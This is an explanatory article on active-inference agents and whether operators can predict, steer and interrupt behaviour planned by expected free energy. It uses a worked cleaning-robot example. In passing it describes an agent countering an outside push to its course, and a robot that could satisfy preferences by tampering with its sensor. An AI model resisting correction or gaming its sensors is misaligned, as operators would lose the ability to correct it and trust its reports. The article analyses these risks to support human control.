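# Active-inference agents and human control: whether behaviour planned by expected free energy can be predicted and corrected

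## What an active-inference agent is and what controlling one requires

Active inference is a framework for describing and building agents that perceive, learn and act by fitting a probabilistic model of the world. It comes from neuroscience, where researchers have used it to simulate reading, eye movements and navigation, and engineers have since applied it to robots and software agents. An active-inference agent's goals are set by a preference distribution, a probability distribution over the outcomes it should bring about, rather than by a reward. The agent chooses actions that minimise expected free energy, a score that rises when predicted outcomes diverge from the preference distribution and when the agent expects to remain uncertain about the world.

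The operator, the person or organisation whose goals the agent is meant to serve, has to write the preference distribution. How much control the operator has afterwards depends on how the agent turns that distribution into behaviour.

### The agent's model of the world

Consider an invented example, in which a robot has to keep the floors of an office clean. Its cheap dust sensor is wrong one time in ten, whether the floor is clean or dirty. The numbers in this example are calculated, not measured. The true condition of the floor is a hidden state, which means the robot cannot see it directly and must infer it from its observations, here the readings "clean" and "dirty".

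For this the robot needs a generative model, which describes how hidden states change under its actions and how they produce observations. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard version, which consists of tables of probabilities. Table A gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. In the robot's A, a correct reading has probability 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. Table B gives the probability of each next state after each action. In the robot's B, vacuuming always leaves the floor clean and waiting changes nothing. Table D gives the starting probabilities, which are equal for a room the robot has not yet entered. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) uses plainer terms and lists three things that govern such an agent: its preferences, a forward model of how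 the environment develops, and an observation model of what the sensors would show.

The agent's generative model can be wrong. *Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes this model from the generative process, the real mechanism by which actions and states lead to observations. If the robot's brush wears out, vacuuming no longer cleans the floor, but table B still gives a clean floor as the result. A learning agent revises its tables by counting how often states and outcomes have occurred together, so it plans with the old table until the counts shift.

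Both perception and planning rely on the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions Q and P over the same outcomes it is

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) ln( Q(x) / P(x) )

The divergence is zero when the distributions Q and P are the same, and it is never negative. Its value depends on their order. If Q gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and P gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51, but swapping Q and P changes it to 0.37.

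Now the robot enters a room and its sensor reads "dirty". Bayes' rule moves the odds of a dirty floor from 0.5 to 0.9. With two states this is a line of arithmetic, but in larger models the exact calculation becomes intractable, so the agent adjusts an approximate distribution Q until it minimises the variational free energy:

F = KL( Q(s) ‖ P(s) ) − E( ln P(o | s) )

Here s stands for hidden states, o for the observation, and E for an average under Q. The first term grows as Q moves away from the starting odds, and the second makes F smaller the more Q favours states that make the observation likely. F cannot fall below −ln P(o), the "surprise" of the observation under the model, and equals it only when Q is the exact Bayesian answer. If the robot kept its even odds after the "dirty" reading, F would be 1.20. Moving to 0.9 lowers F to its minimum of 0.69. F covers only observations the robot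 already has.

### Scoring what to do next

A policy is a candidate sequence of actions that the agent scores before acting. For each policy the agent runs its model forward, works out which states and observations to expect, and computes the expected free energy:

G(π) = KL( Q(o | π) ‖ P(o) ) + E( H( P(o | s) ) )

Q(o | π) is the distribution of observations that the model predicts under policy π, and P(o) is the preference distribution. The first term is the risk, in the technical sense of how far predicted outcomes diverge from preferred ones. The second term is the ambiguity, which is high when a policy leads to states in which the sensors are noisy. H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Policies with lower scores are better.

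Suppose the operator sets a preference of 0.9 for the reading "clean" and 0.1 for "dirty". The robot stands at the door of another room with no reading yet, so the odds are even again. Its three policies are to vacuum, to wait, and to take a reading after switching on a lamp that eliminates the sensor's errors.

| Policy | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected log-preference | Information gain | Expected free energy |
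|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 0.000 | 0.325 | −0.325 | 0.000 | 0.325 |
| Lamp and reading | 0.511 | 0.000 | −1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| Wait | 0.511 | 0.325 | −1.204 | 0.368 | 0.836 |

Vacuuming scores best because it leaves the floor certainly clean. The faulty sensor will then show "clean" nine times in ten, which is exactly the preferred distribution. Neither the lamp nor waiting changes the floor, and their risk is identical. The lamp scores better than waiting only because it removes the noise from the reading.

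The fourth and fifth columns come from an equivalent way of writing the same score:

G(π) = −E( ln P(o) ) − information gain

The first part is the negative expected log-preference, so policies score well if they lead to observations that the operator gave high probability. Information gain is how much the agent expects to learn from the policy, measured as the average KL divergence between its distribution over hidden states after the observation and before it. The lamp's information gain is 0.693, which is all of the robot's uncertainty about a two-way question. Vacuuming has zero information gain because the answer is already in the model. Either form gives the last column of the table.

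The equality holds when the preference distribution is over observations, such as readings. An operator may prefer to define it over hidden states, such as floors. Risk then compares predicted states with preferred states, and the 2020 synthesis by Da Costa and colleagues shows that the second form becomes only a lower bound on the first. A designer who uses the two forms interchangeably in that case can produce an agent that ranks policies differently from the intended design.

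Information gain can also concern the agent's own model. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) includes separate terms for what the agent would learn from a policy about its observation table and its transition table, so a policy gets a better score for trying a new brush that the robot is unsure about. Policies usually run over several steps, and the agent adds up the expected free energy of each step. The number of policies grows exponentially with the length of the plan. The same paper compares ways of writing preferences in a nine-square grid world, where four actions over four steps make 256 policies.

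### From scores to choices

To turn scores into choices, the agent uses the softmax function, which converts a list of numbers into probabilities:

probability of π ∝ exp( −γ G(π) )

The precision, γ, sets how sharply the agent favours policies with lower expected free energy. If two policies score 1.0 and 2.0, then at precision 1 the better one is e ≈ 2.72 times as probable as the worse, which gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. At precision 4 the ratio is e⁴ ≈ 54.6, and the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02. At a given precision, only the difference between the scores matters, so policies scoring 11.0 and 12.0 would have the same probabilities.

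At precision 1, the cleaning robot assigns a probability of 0.41 to vacuuming, 0.34 to the lamp and 0.25 to waiting. At precision 4, these become 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08. If the robot draws its policy at random from these probabilities, at precision 1 it waits at the door of a possibly dirty room one time in four, even though its preferences are right and its model is accurate.

Not every agent chooses its policy at random. Torresan and colleagues and the 2020 synthesis both describe an agent that adds up the probabilities of all policies that begin with the same action, then takes the action with the largest total. If one policy with probability 0.4 starts by going left and two policies with probability 0.3 each start by going right, the agent goes right, even though its most probable policy starts by going left. With one-step policies, the rule always selects the policy with the lowest score,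 so the cleaning robot would vacuum at any precision. An operator who knows the scores and the precision therefore also needs to know the selection rule to predict what the robot will do.

*Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) describes a version of the choice rule in which precision has its own probability distribution instead of a fixed value, and smaller values make decisions more random. Fuller versions also add a term for habits and another for how well each policy accounts for the observations so far, so an operator who computes only expected free energy is using only part of the rule.

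### Where the framework came from

The neuroscientist Karl Friston is the main figure behind active inference. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, trace it from Helmholtz's idea that perception is unconscious inference, through the predictive-coding models of the brain around 2000, to the proposal in the mid-2000s that action optimises the same quantity as perception. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, made the contrast with reward explicit. They solved the mountain-car problem, a standard benchmark in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill, using a distribution of desired states instead of reward, value or utility. That agent did not yet plan with expected free energy. Later, *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* showed how prior beliefs could replace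 the cost functions of optimal control, and by 2016 Friston and colleagues had developed the scheme in which policies follow a softmax of expected free energy.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward. In *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) treat reward as part of the environment, so it differs from one environment to another, and preferences as part of the agent, which keeps them in any environment. The distinction is less clear in practice. Torresan and colleagues point out that larger active-inference systems often take the reward from a reinforcement-learning environment, treat it as one more observation, and mark high values as preferred. The logarithm of a preference can also be read as a reward. With the cleaning robot's preferences of 0.9 for "clean" and 0.1 for "dirty", a "clean"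 reading is then worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more than a "dirty" one. This translation does not cover information gain, which plain reward maximisation lacks and reinforcement-learning designers often add as a separate exploration bonus.

Proponents such as Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, call the framework transparent because the user writes the agent's goals explicitly into its world model, and cautious because the risk term steers the agent away from disfavoured outcomes. Critics answer that writing a preference distribution is simply reward design. Torresan and colleagues, who work in the field, concede that it "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function".

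### Three tests of control

For an operator's purposes, an agent is controllable if the operator can predict its behaviour from the written specification, steer it by changing that specification, and correct or stop it while it runs. An agent can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, a wind-up toy is easy to predict but gives its operator almost no way to steer it.

The claim of transparency applies most directly to prediction. According to *Active Inference* (2026), when such an agent behaves unexpectedly, the fault lies in mis-specified beliefs, unusual preferences or incorrect model assumptions, and never in the decision mechanism, which always optimises expected free energy. This is true by construction for an agent that carries out the equations exactly. The operator therefore knows where to look for a fault, but this does not make the behaviour foreseeable, because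 the preference distribution is only one of several inputs.

Changing table B can change the robot's best policy even if its preferences stay the same. Suppose the robot's model gives vacuuming only a 40 per cent chance of cleaning a dirty floor. The predicted chance of a "clean" reading after vacuuming drops from 0.9 to 0.66, and the score of vacuuming rises from 0.325 to 0.536, which is worse than the lamp's 0.511. The best policy is now to switch on the lamp and look. To predict the robot, the operator therefore needs the whole specification: preferences, model tables, precision and selection rule. If the tables change through learning, the operator needs the current ones.

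Steering succeeds when a change in the specification moves behaviour in the direction the operator intended. Suppose the operator wants the robot to stay idle for the afternoon and reasons that an agent with no preference will have no reason to act. The operator therefore sets the preference distribution to 0.5 for "clean" and 0.5 for "dirty". Vacuuming now scores 0.693, waiting 0.325 and the lamp exactly zero. The robot stops vacuuming, but its best policy is to go round switching on lamps and taking readings, because expected free energy without preferences reduces to information gain, as the 2020 synthesis notes. The robot has followed the change precisely without becoming idle. To make it idle, the operator has to specify a preference for idleness, or for some observation that only an idle robot produces.

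The remaining test is interrupting an agent that is already acting. Suppose people walk in for a meeting and the operator wants the robot to leave the room half done. The formula for G contains no term for an operator or a stop button. A stop command can cut the motors from outside, regardless of the agent's scores, or it can reach the agent as an observation. If it arrives as an observation, its effect depends on the agent's model and preference distribution.

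Murray-Smith and colleagues expect interfaces built on active inference to be better at "remaining stable and controllable in a wide variety of conditions", because these agents act to stay within a comfortable range. Theirs is a theory paper with no implementation or results. Their argument is a good reason to expect stability, but it is less clear that such an agent would yield to correction, since a correction also pushes the agent off its course. In a small simulation of this effect, Friston and colleagues (2009) built an agent whose model predicted that it would move along a looping path, a Lorenz attractor, in an environment where it would otherwise have come to rest. When they pushed the agent with an outside force, its actions countered the push and its path stayed essentially the same. With action switched off, the same force made it wander about the resting point. The simulated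 agent did not plan, and no part of its model represented a person with the authority to push it, so the result does not transfer directly to a cleaning robot that scores policies.

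## Writing an operator's goal as a probability distribution

Animals have built-in preferences, such as the body temperature they must maintain, but someone has to specify an artificial agent's preferences. Mazzaglia and colleagues say that how to do this is unresolved for many practical applications, and Torresan and colleagues say it has received "hardly any attention" in the literature. The evidence is mostly mathematical, with one small simulation.

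### Readings, floors or rewards

The operator first has to decide what the preferences are about. So far the cleaning robot has had preferences over observations, 0.9 for the reading "clean" and 0.1 for "dirty". To write these, the operator has to list the possible readings and decide how strongly to prefer each, but doesn't need to know the hidden states in the robot's model. If the robot had a camera, the operator could specify the preference with a few photos of clean floors. But new images would be hard to match to those photos, because the same carpet looks different in nearly every pixel at noon and at dusk. According to Mazzaglia and colleagues, active-inference systems have rarely used observation preferences because complex observations are so hard to match. The robot could also satisfy such a preference by tampering with its sensor.

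Preferences over hidden states describe the floor itself, which is what the operator cares about. To write them, the operator needs a finished model and has to know what its states mean. This is easy for a robot with two states, or in the grid world of Torresan and colleagues, where each state is a square and the agent always knows which square it is on. It is much harder when a neural network has learned the states from data. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, point out that such states may be entangled and hard to interpret, so the operator may find no state that stands for "clean floor". The operator can partly avoid this problem by giving the agent examples of preferred observations and letting its inference model work out the corresponding states. Roboticists have done this in simulated and realistic set-ups. The operator then depends on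 the agent inferring the right states.

A designer can also treat the reward from a reinforcement-learning environment as one more observation, as larger systems often do. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe another method, which adds a yes-or-no variable for whether a time step was optimal. The probability of "yes" is exp(r), where r is the reward, so r is the log-preference. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, this works only if no reward is above zero, and a designer may first have to subtract a constant from all the rewards.

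Either way, someone must already have written a reward function. Benchmark environments come with one but offices do not, and Mazzaglia and colleagues warn that the approach works well only in well-engineered environments. An operator who has expert demonstrations but no reward function might have the agent learn the preferences from them, as *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) proposes.

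### Turning losses into probabilities

An operator may find it easier to say how bad an outcome is than how probable it should be. A Boltzmann distribution, borrowed from statistical physics, converts one into the other. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, define it for rewards. With a loss L, which is a reward with its sign reversed, it reads

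P(x) = exp( −β L(x) ) / Σ exp( −β L(y) )

The sum runs over every outcome y on the list, so the probabilities add up to 1. The inverse temperature, β, sets how strongly a difference in loss affects probability. For any two outcomes, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(β × the difference in loss).

This gives the operator a simple way to choose β. Suppose the losses run from 0 to 10, and the operator wants the best outcome to be 1,000 times as probable as the worst. Then exp(10β) must equal 1,000, so β is ln(1000)/10, or about 0.69. Each extra unit of loss then roughly halves the probability. The table applies this value to a robot that can see the condition of the floor without error. The last column shows what happens when the operator later adds a fifth outcome, a damp floor.

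| Outcome | Loss | exp(−βL) | Probability, four outcomes | Probability, five outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 1.000 | 0.875 | 0.608 |
| Damp | 1 | 0.501 | – | 0.305 |
| Dusty | 3 | 0.126 | 0.110 | 0.077 |
| Muddy | 6 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Carpet torn | 10 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0006 |

Once the best and worst outcomes have fixed β, the losses determine the relative probabilities of the outcomes in between. Here a clean floor is about eight times as probable as a dusty one. If that ratio seems wrong, the operator should change the loss for dust, because changing β would change all the other ratios too. Adding the same amount to every loss doesn't affect the probabilities. But if the operator converts the losses from euros to cents without dividing β by 100, the ratio of the best outcome's probability to the worst's goes from 1,000 to 10³⁰⁰.

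The probability ratio also depends on the length of the plan, because Da Costa and colleagues extend the distribution to sequences of states by multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps. Over five steps, a floor that is clean throughout is 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, times as probable as a carpet that is torn throughout. An operator who wanted a ratio of 1,000 for the whole plan would need a β of 0.14.

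Risk measures the distance between the predicted and preferred distributions of outcomes, so it is lowest when the agent expects outcomes to occur in the preferred proportions. An agent whose preferences are translated from a loss therefore does not simply minimise that loss. With the four outcomes in the table, a policy that always leaves the floor clean has a risk of 0.133. A policy that leaves it clean 87.5 per cent of the time, and otherwise dusty, muddy or torn in the proportions listed, has a risk of zero. This second policy tears about one carpet in every 1,140 cleanings, although the operator gave a torn carpet the worst loss on the list and probably did not want any torn.

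The discrepancy shrinks as β grows. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, if the agent knows how its actions change the world, then as β goes to infinity any action sequence with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. In that limit, all the probability is divided equally among the best outcomes. At any finite β, spreading out its outcomes still improves a policy's score.

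Torresan and colleagues saw a related effect in their simulation, in which agents had to reach a corner four moves away. When one preference distribution applied at every step, agents at some stages scored failing policies better than successful ones. The agents had rarely tried those failing policies, so their predictions were spread over many squares. A spread-out prediction diverges less from a peaked preference than a confident prediction of the wrong square does.

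Risk can be higher for a policy that reaches the goal than for one whose outcome the agent cannot predict. Suppose the goal square has a preferred probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares has 0.01. The risk at one step is 4.61 if the agent is certain of landing on a wrong square, but only 1.91 if it considers all nine squares equally likely. A successful policy has to cross three wrong squares before it arrives, so its risk over four steps is 13.9, against 7.6 for a policy under which all nine squares are equally likely at every step. One remedy in the paper is to write a separate preference distribution for each step, with the peak on the square where the agent should be by then, but this requires the operator to know the route in advance.

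### Adding outcomes and ruling them out

When the operator added the damp floor to the table, every other probability fell by about 30 per cent. The ratios between the old outcomes stayed the same, and the scores of all policies that never lead to a damp floor rose by the same amount, so the ranking of those policies did not change. Editing the probabilities by hand can change those ratios. Taking 0.1 from "clean" to make room for "damp", for example, makes a clean floor less attractive relative to a dusty one. It is safer to add the new outcome to the list of losses and recompute the probabilities.

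How finely the operator divides the list of outcomes also affects the robot's choice. Suppose the operator replaces "dusty" with ten different patterns of dust, each with the old loss of 3. Each pattern has the same weight as "dusty" had before, so together they are now more probable than a clean floor, at 0.55 against 0.44. A policy that is certain to leave the floor clean then scores 0.82, while one that leaves it dusty in a pattern the robot cannot predict scores 0.59. The dusty policy has the lower score, so the robot should leave the dust. With the original list, the clean policy scored 0.13 and the dusty one 2.21, although the operator's opinion of dust has not changed. If the ten patterns are equally bad, the operator can avoid this by dividing the old weight for dust among them.

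The Boltzmann formula gives every listed outcome with a finite loss a probability above zero, but an operator might set a probability to zero by hand to forbid an outcome. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any policy with even the slightest predicted chance of that outcome then has an infinite expected free energy. A one-in-a-million chance of a torn carpet gets the same infinite score as a certainty of one. If every policy carries some chance of the forbidden outcome, all the scores are infinite and the softmax cannot compare them. This happens to the original robot if the operator gives the reading "dirty" a probability of zero, because the cheap sensor shows "dirty" one time in ten even after vacuuming.

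Replacing the zero with a tiny number, such as 10⁻¹⁶, avoids the infinities but weakens the prohibition. A policy that is certain to tear the carpet now has a penalty of 36.8, which is large enough to rule it out. A policy that tears it once in a thousand cleanings, and otherwise does what the operator prefers, has a penalty of about 0.03, which a modest advantage elsewhere can outweigh. If the operator means "never", removing the offending actions from the list of policies is more reliable, provided the operator can identify them.

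### Preferences that the sensor cannot match

The example of the robot that gets a "dirty" reading from a clean floor shows that an operator can write down a distribution of readings that no condition of the floor would produce.

Champion and colleagues analyse this in a setting where a single target distribution covers both hidden states and observations. They assume that states produce observations in the target in the same way as in the agent's model, through table A. The preferred observations then have to follow from the preferred states:

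preferred observations = A × preferred states

Their example is a sensor that is right 60 per cent of the time in each of two states, with an operator who wants the first reading 80 per cent of the time. The first reading appears 60 per cent of the time if the world is always in the first state, and 40 per cent if it is always in the second. Any mixture of the two states falls between these limits, so 80 per cent is impossible. Solving the equation for the state probabilities anyway gives 2 for the first state and −1 for the second, which add up to 1 but are not valid probabilities. Rescaling does not help, because the equation has only this one solution.

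For the cleaning robot, the limits are 0.1 and 0.9. Its preference of 0.9 for "clean" is just possible, and corresponds to a floor that is always clean. A preference of 0.95 would need the floor to be clean 106 per cent of the time. This mistake is easy to make with the Boltzmann recipe, because applying the ratio of 1,000 to the two readings gives "clean" a probability of 0.999, which is outside the limits. With more states and readings, the allowed preferences are still the mixtures of the columns of A. The operator is free to choose any distribution only if each state produces its own distinct reading without error.

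An agent with such preferences can still work. Champion and colleagues say that working implementations exist both with preferences over observations and with preferences over states. If the robot's preference for "clean" is 0.95, vacuuming scores 0.346, the lamp 0.830 and waiting 1.155, so it still vacuums, although its risk never reaches zero. However, no preference over floors corresponds to the operator's preference over readings, so an agent that uses both kinds of preference together can have problems. The proof is about the mathematics of the framework, and Champion and colleagues leave it to experiments to determine how much the mismatch affects behaviour in practice.

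The effect of a preference depends on the sensor, even when the preference is within the limits. Suppose the robot comes to a room that is 90 per cent likely to be clean, and its preference for a "clean" reading is the original 0.9. With the cheap sensor, vacuuming scores 0.325 and waiting 0.355, so it vacuums. If the operator then fits a perfect sensor, vacuuming scores 0.105. Waiting scores zero, because the readings the robot expects from leaving the room alone are exactly 90 per cent "clean", so it waits. The preference of 0.9 that amounted to "always clean" with the cheap sensor now means "clean nine times in ten".

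A preference over the floor itself does not shift in this way. If the operator gives a clean floor a probability of 0.99, the robot vacuums the room with either sensor. Champion and colleagues consider preferences over states safer in one respect, since they are always valid, but add that preferences over observations are often more practical, because the designer may not have a full model yet. The designer of a small, hand-built model already has the full model, so states seem the better choice there. An operator who has to use observations should recalculate the preferences whenever the sensor changes.

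### What the operator can read from the result

An operator can read from the finished distribution which listed outcomes the agent should favour and by how much. If the distribution came from losses, the operator can recover those losses, up to a constant, by taking the logarithm of each probability and dividing by −β. This is a useful check, particularly after someone has adjusted the probabilities by hand. The operator can also treat the probabilities as frequencies and ask whether each outcome would be acceptable if it occurred that often.

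*Active Inference* presents preferences as a way to avoid badly specified rewards. Critics call this reward design, and the Boltzmann formula supports them, because it carries every error and omission in a reward function over into the preferences. Specifying preferences does, however, require the operator to list the outcomes explicitly, so a colleague can check the list for gaps.

Gaps are serious because an outcome that is missing from the model has no effect on the score. Suppose the robot has a quiet and a loud setting, and neither the states nor the readings in its model include noise. If both settings clean equally well, their scores are identical, even if the loud one disrupts many meetings. If the quiet setting fails on one dirty floor in twenty, it scores 0.327 in a room with even odds, against 0.325 for the loud one. A robot that always takes the lowest score will then always choose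 the loud setting, although the difference is only 0.002, because the noise doesn't count against it.

Giving "quiet" and "loud" a probability of 0.5 each until someone has an opinion still expresses a preference. Suppose the robot has an accurate microphone, and noise has no bearing on how clean the floor gets. A setting that is always quiet then adds 0.693 to the risk, and so does one that is always loud. A setting that switches between the two at random adds nothing, because it produces the even split that the preference describes. The robot therefore favours erratic noise, which perhaps nobody in the office would have chosen. If the operator does not care about noise, it is better to leave out both the preference about it and any reward for learning about it.

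If the operator does care about noise, it needs a loss of its own, and the number of combinations to score grows quickly with each added feature. Ten features with two possible values each make 1,024 combinations. The usual shortcut is to write a separate preference for each feature and multiply them, which takes only twenty numbers, but then the preferences can't depend on one another. With separate preferences for noise and for whether the room is occupied, a loud robot incurs the same noise penalty in an empty room as during a meeting. To allow noise when nobody is there, the operator has to anticipate situations like the meeting and write a joint preference for the two features.

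## Choosing the planning objective

The agent needs a rule for scoring policies against the preference distribution the operator has written. Active inference normally uses expected free energy, but other rules can produce different behaviour from the same preferences. The evidence on how the rules differ consists of proofs, short calculations and a few simulations in small mazes and grid worlds.

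### Matching a distribution or seeking the best outcome

Suppose the cleaning robot has a perfect sensor and a choice of two carpet shampoos. The operator has written a preference of 0.9 for "good", a clean carpet, and 0.1 for "bad", a stained one. The reliable shampoo always gives "good". The unreliable one gives "bad" one time in ten, and the robot's model has both facts right. A perfect sensor has no ambiguity, so expected free energy is just the risk:

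reliable: 1 × ln(1 / 0.9) = 0.105

unreliable: 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.9) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.1) = 0

The lower score wins, so the robot picks the shampoo that stains one carpet in ten.

A utility maximiser with the same numbers would make the opposite choice and pick the reliable shampoo. If the utility of each outcome is the logarithm of its preferred probability, the reliable shampoo has the higher expected utility, at −0.105 compared with −0.325 for the unreliable one.

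These two rules differ only in the entropy term. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa et al.) expresses risk as the expected surprise of the outcomes, which is the negative expected log-preference, minus their entropy. The reliable shampoo has only one possible outcome, so its entropy is zero and its score stays at 0.105. The unreliable shampoo has an entropy of 0.325, which equals its expected surprise, so its score is zero. A utility maximiser ignores entropy and seeks the best outcome, whereas expected free energy rewards a spread of outcomes until they occur in the preferred proportions.

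The same 0.325 appears as information gain when the score is written in its other form. How the carpet will turn out is uncertain until the robot uses the unreliable shampoo and sees the result, so the formula counts the result as information gained. But that uncertainty exists only because the robot chose an unreliable shampoo.

The match does not have to be exact. A shampoo that stains one carpet in five scores 0.044, which is still better than the 0.105 for one that never stains. The same is true of any staining rate above zero and below about 26 per cent.

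Whether this is a fault depends on what the operator meant by 0.9. If the robot had to patrol two corridors and the operator wanted it in the main one nine times in ten, matching the distribution would be right. An operator is very unlikely to mean 0.9 as a target frequency when the preference is about stains.

Researchers who use active inference to explain human behaviour see the entropy term as a strength. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, argued that people also try to keep their options open, and found that surprise minimisation explained choices in a simple two-option task better than utility maximisation. This evidence about how people choose gives an operator no reason to want a robot that chooses the same way.

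### What sharper preferences change

The two rules agree in the limit of infinitely sharp preferences if the agent knows exactly how its actions change the world. Da Costa and colleagues also require exact inference about any hidden states and a finite number of planning steps. Even then, if several policies tie for the highest expected reward, the agent chooses between them by entropy, or how varied its future states are, minus a penalty for ambiguity if its sensors are noisy.

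In practice an operator can only make preferences sharper, never infinitely sharp. The table shows what this does to the choice of shampoo.

| Preferred probability of "good" | Score of the reliable shampoo | Score of the unreliable shampoo | Staining rate below which an unreliable shampoo wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.000 | 26% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.144 | 2.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.367 | 0.27% |

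At 0.99 the robot switches to the reliable shampoo, but it would still reject that shampoo in favour of one that stained one carpet in a hundred. It accepts staining rates up to roughly 2.7 times the preferred probability of "bad", so each extra nine cuts that limit tenfold but never to zero. The advantage of the unreliable shampoo also shrinks, to at most 0.001 in the last row, so almost any other difference between the policies would outweigh it.

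Sharpening does not help with a separate problem that arises in plans of more than one step. Suppose the robot has to reach a dirty room on another floor. The lift lets it out at either end of a corridor with equal probability, and the room is to the left from one end and to the right from the other. A ramp gets the robot there 60 per cent of the time, whichever way it turns afterwards. Each policy fixes its actions in advance, so "lift, then left" and "lift, then right" each succeed only half the time, and the robot takes the ramp. If it could plan to take the lift and then turn according to where it came out, it would always arrive.

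For this reason, the standard scheme, which scores fixed sequences, is guaranteed to maximise reward only when it plans one step ahead. Da Costa and colleagues prove that a recursive version called sophisticated inference maximises reward over any finite number of steps, under the same conditions. It scores each action assuming that the agent will take the best next action from wherever it ends up. In the limit of sharp preferences, this is backward induction, the textbook method of solving a decision problem from its last step to its first. The usual implementation approximates its inference about hidden states to save computation, so in practice the guarantee depends on how accurate that approximation is.

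### Two other free energies

An operator who dislikes the preference for unreliable shampoo could change the objective. Active-inference researchers have often presented expected free energy as the natural extension of variational free energy, the quantity that governs perception. The argument is that an agent which minimises free energy now should choose policies that will minimise it later, averaging over the observations it might get. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, carried out that extension literally and got a different formula, which they call the free energy of the future:

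FEF(π) = −E( ln P̃(o | s) ) + information gain

P̃(o | s) is a version of the observation table that the designer has biased towards preferred observations. Information gain has a plus sign in this formula, so a policy scores worse the more the agent expects to learn from it. The sign comes from variational free energy, which is used for perception and penalises moving beliefs away from where they started. Subtracting the information gain from this formula gives expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the drive to explore is there "by construction" and does not follow from minimising free energy into the future.

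They propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which measures the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it desires:

FEEF(π) = E( KL( Q(o | s) ‖ P(o) ) ) − information gain

The free energy of the expected future includes the same information gain as expected free energy, with the same sign, but it also subtracts the ambiguity, so a policy scores better if it leads to noisy observations. Millidge and colleagues regard this as an extra push to explore and recommend the formula as a straightforward substitute for expected free energy. But expected free energy is the sum of risk and ambiguity, so subtracting the ambiguity leaves only the risk. If the preferences are over observations, an agent with this objective only tries to match its predicted observations to the preferred distribution.

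The next table gives the scores for the cleaning robot's original three policies. The robot uses its cheap sensor, the floor is equally likely to be clean or dirty, and the preference for the reading "clean" is 0.9. In the row for the free energy of the future, the biased table is assumed to give the reading "clean" a probability of 0.9 whether the floor is clean or dirty.

| Objective (lower is better) | Vacuum | Lamp and reading | Wait |
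|---|---|---|---|
| Negative expected log-preference | 0.325 | 1.204 | 1.204 |
| Expected free energy | 0.325 | 0.511 | 0.836 |
| Free energy of the future | 0.325 | 1.897 | 1.572 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0.000 | 0.511 | 0.511 |

All four objectives choose vacuuming on an ordinary day, so an operator watching the robot could not tell which one it was using. If the vacuum motor fails, a robot using expected free energy switches on the lamp and finds out whether the floor is dirty. A robot using the free energy of the future waits in poor light, because a good reading would change its beliefs more than a bad one. The free energy of the future does choose the reliable shampoo, by 0.105 to 0.650, but an agent that avoids finding things out seems poorly suited to work that people need to check.

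The free energy of the expected future gives the lamp and waiting the same score. Millidge and colleagues expect agents with this objective to explore exactly as agents with expected free energy do, since the information term is identical. The lamp's information gain is 0.325 higher, but in this room the objective also gives the cheap sensor's noise a bonus of 0.325, which cancels the difference. An agent with this objective also picks the unreliable shampoo, because with a perfect sensor there is no ambiguity to subtract.

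The penalty on learning depends on how the designer builds preferences into the model. Millidge and colleagues write expected free energy with a biased model, which multiplies the preference distribution by the agent's ordinary beliefs about states given each observation. If the designer also uses that model for the free energy of the future, the penalty cancels and the third row matches the first. An operator therefore can't predict the agent's behaviour from the name of the objective alone and needs to see the formula as implemented, including the biased model.

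### Planning as ordinary inference

More recent work keeps expected free energy and looks for a model in which minimising it is ordinary inference. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, multiply the generative model by the preference distribution and by three extra factors, which they call epistemic priors. Minimising variational free energy on this enlarged model then amounts to minimising the average expected free energy plus a complexity term, a split that a 2025 version of the paper had already stated as a theorem. The resulting choice rule is

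probability of π ∝ exp( −P(π) − G(π) − C(π) )

Here P(π) is the negative logarithm of the policy's probability before planning. An operator can raise it to penalise a policy without changing the preferences. C(π) is the complexity, which measures how far the agent's predictions under the policy depart from its own generative model.

The complexity term penalises wishful thinking, a known problem when planning is treated as inference. If an agent assumes that it has reached its goal and asks which actions probably led there, it can also assume that it was lucky. For example, an agent that assumes it is rich can overrate buying a lottery ticket, because a win would explain its wealth.

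The preference for the unreliable shampoo comes from one of the extra factors, which multiplies a policy's weight by the exponential of the entropy of its future states. Nuijten and colleagues interpret this as a preference for flexibility. Without this factor, the reliable shampoo has a weight of 0.90 and the unreliable one 0.72. The factor is 1 for the reliable shampoo, so its weight stays at 0.90, and 1.38 for the unreliable one, which raises its weight to 1.00. A designer could in principle leave this factor out and keep the other two, which favour clear observations and learning about the model's parameters.

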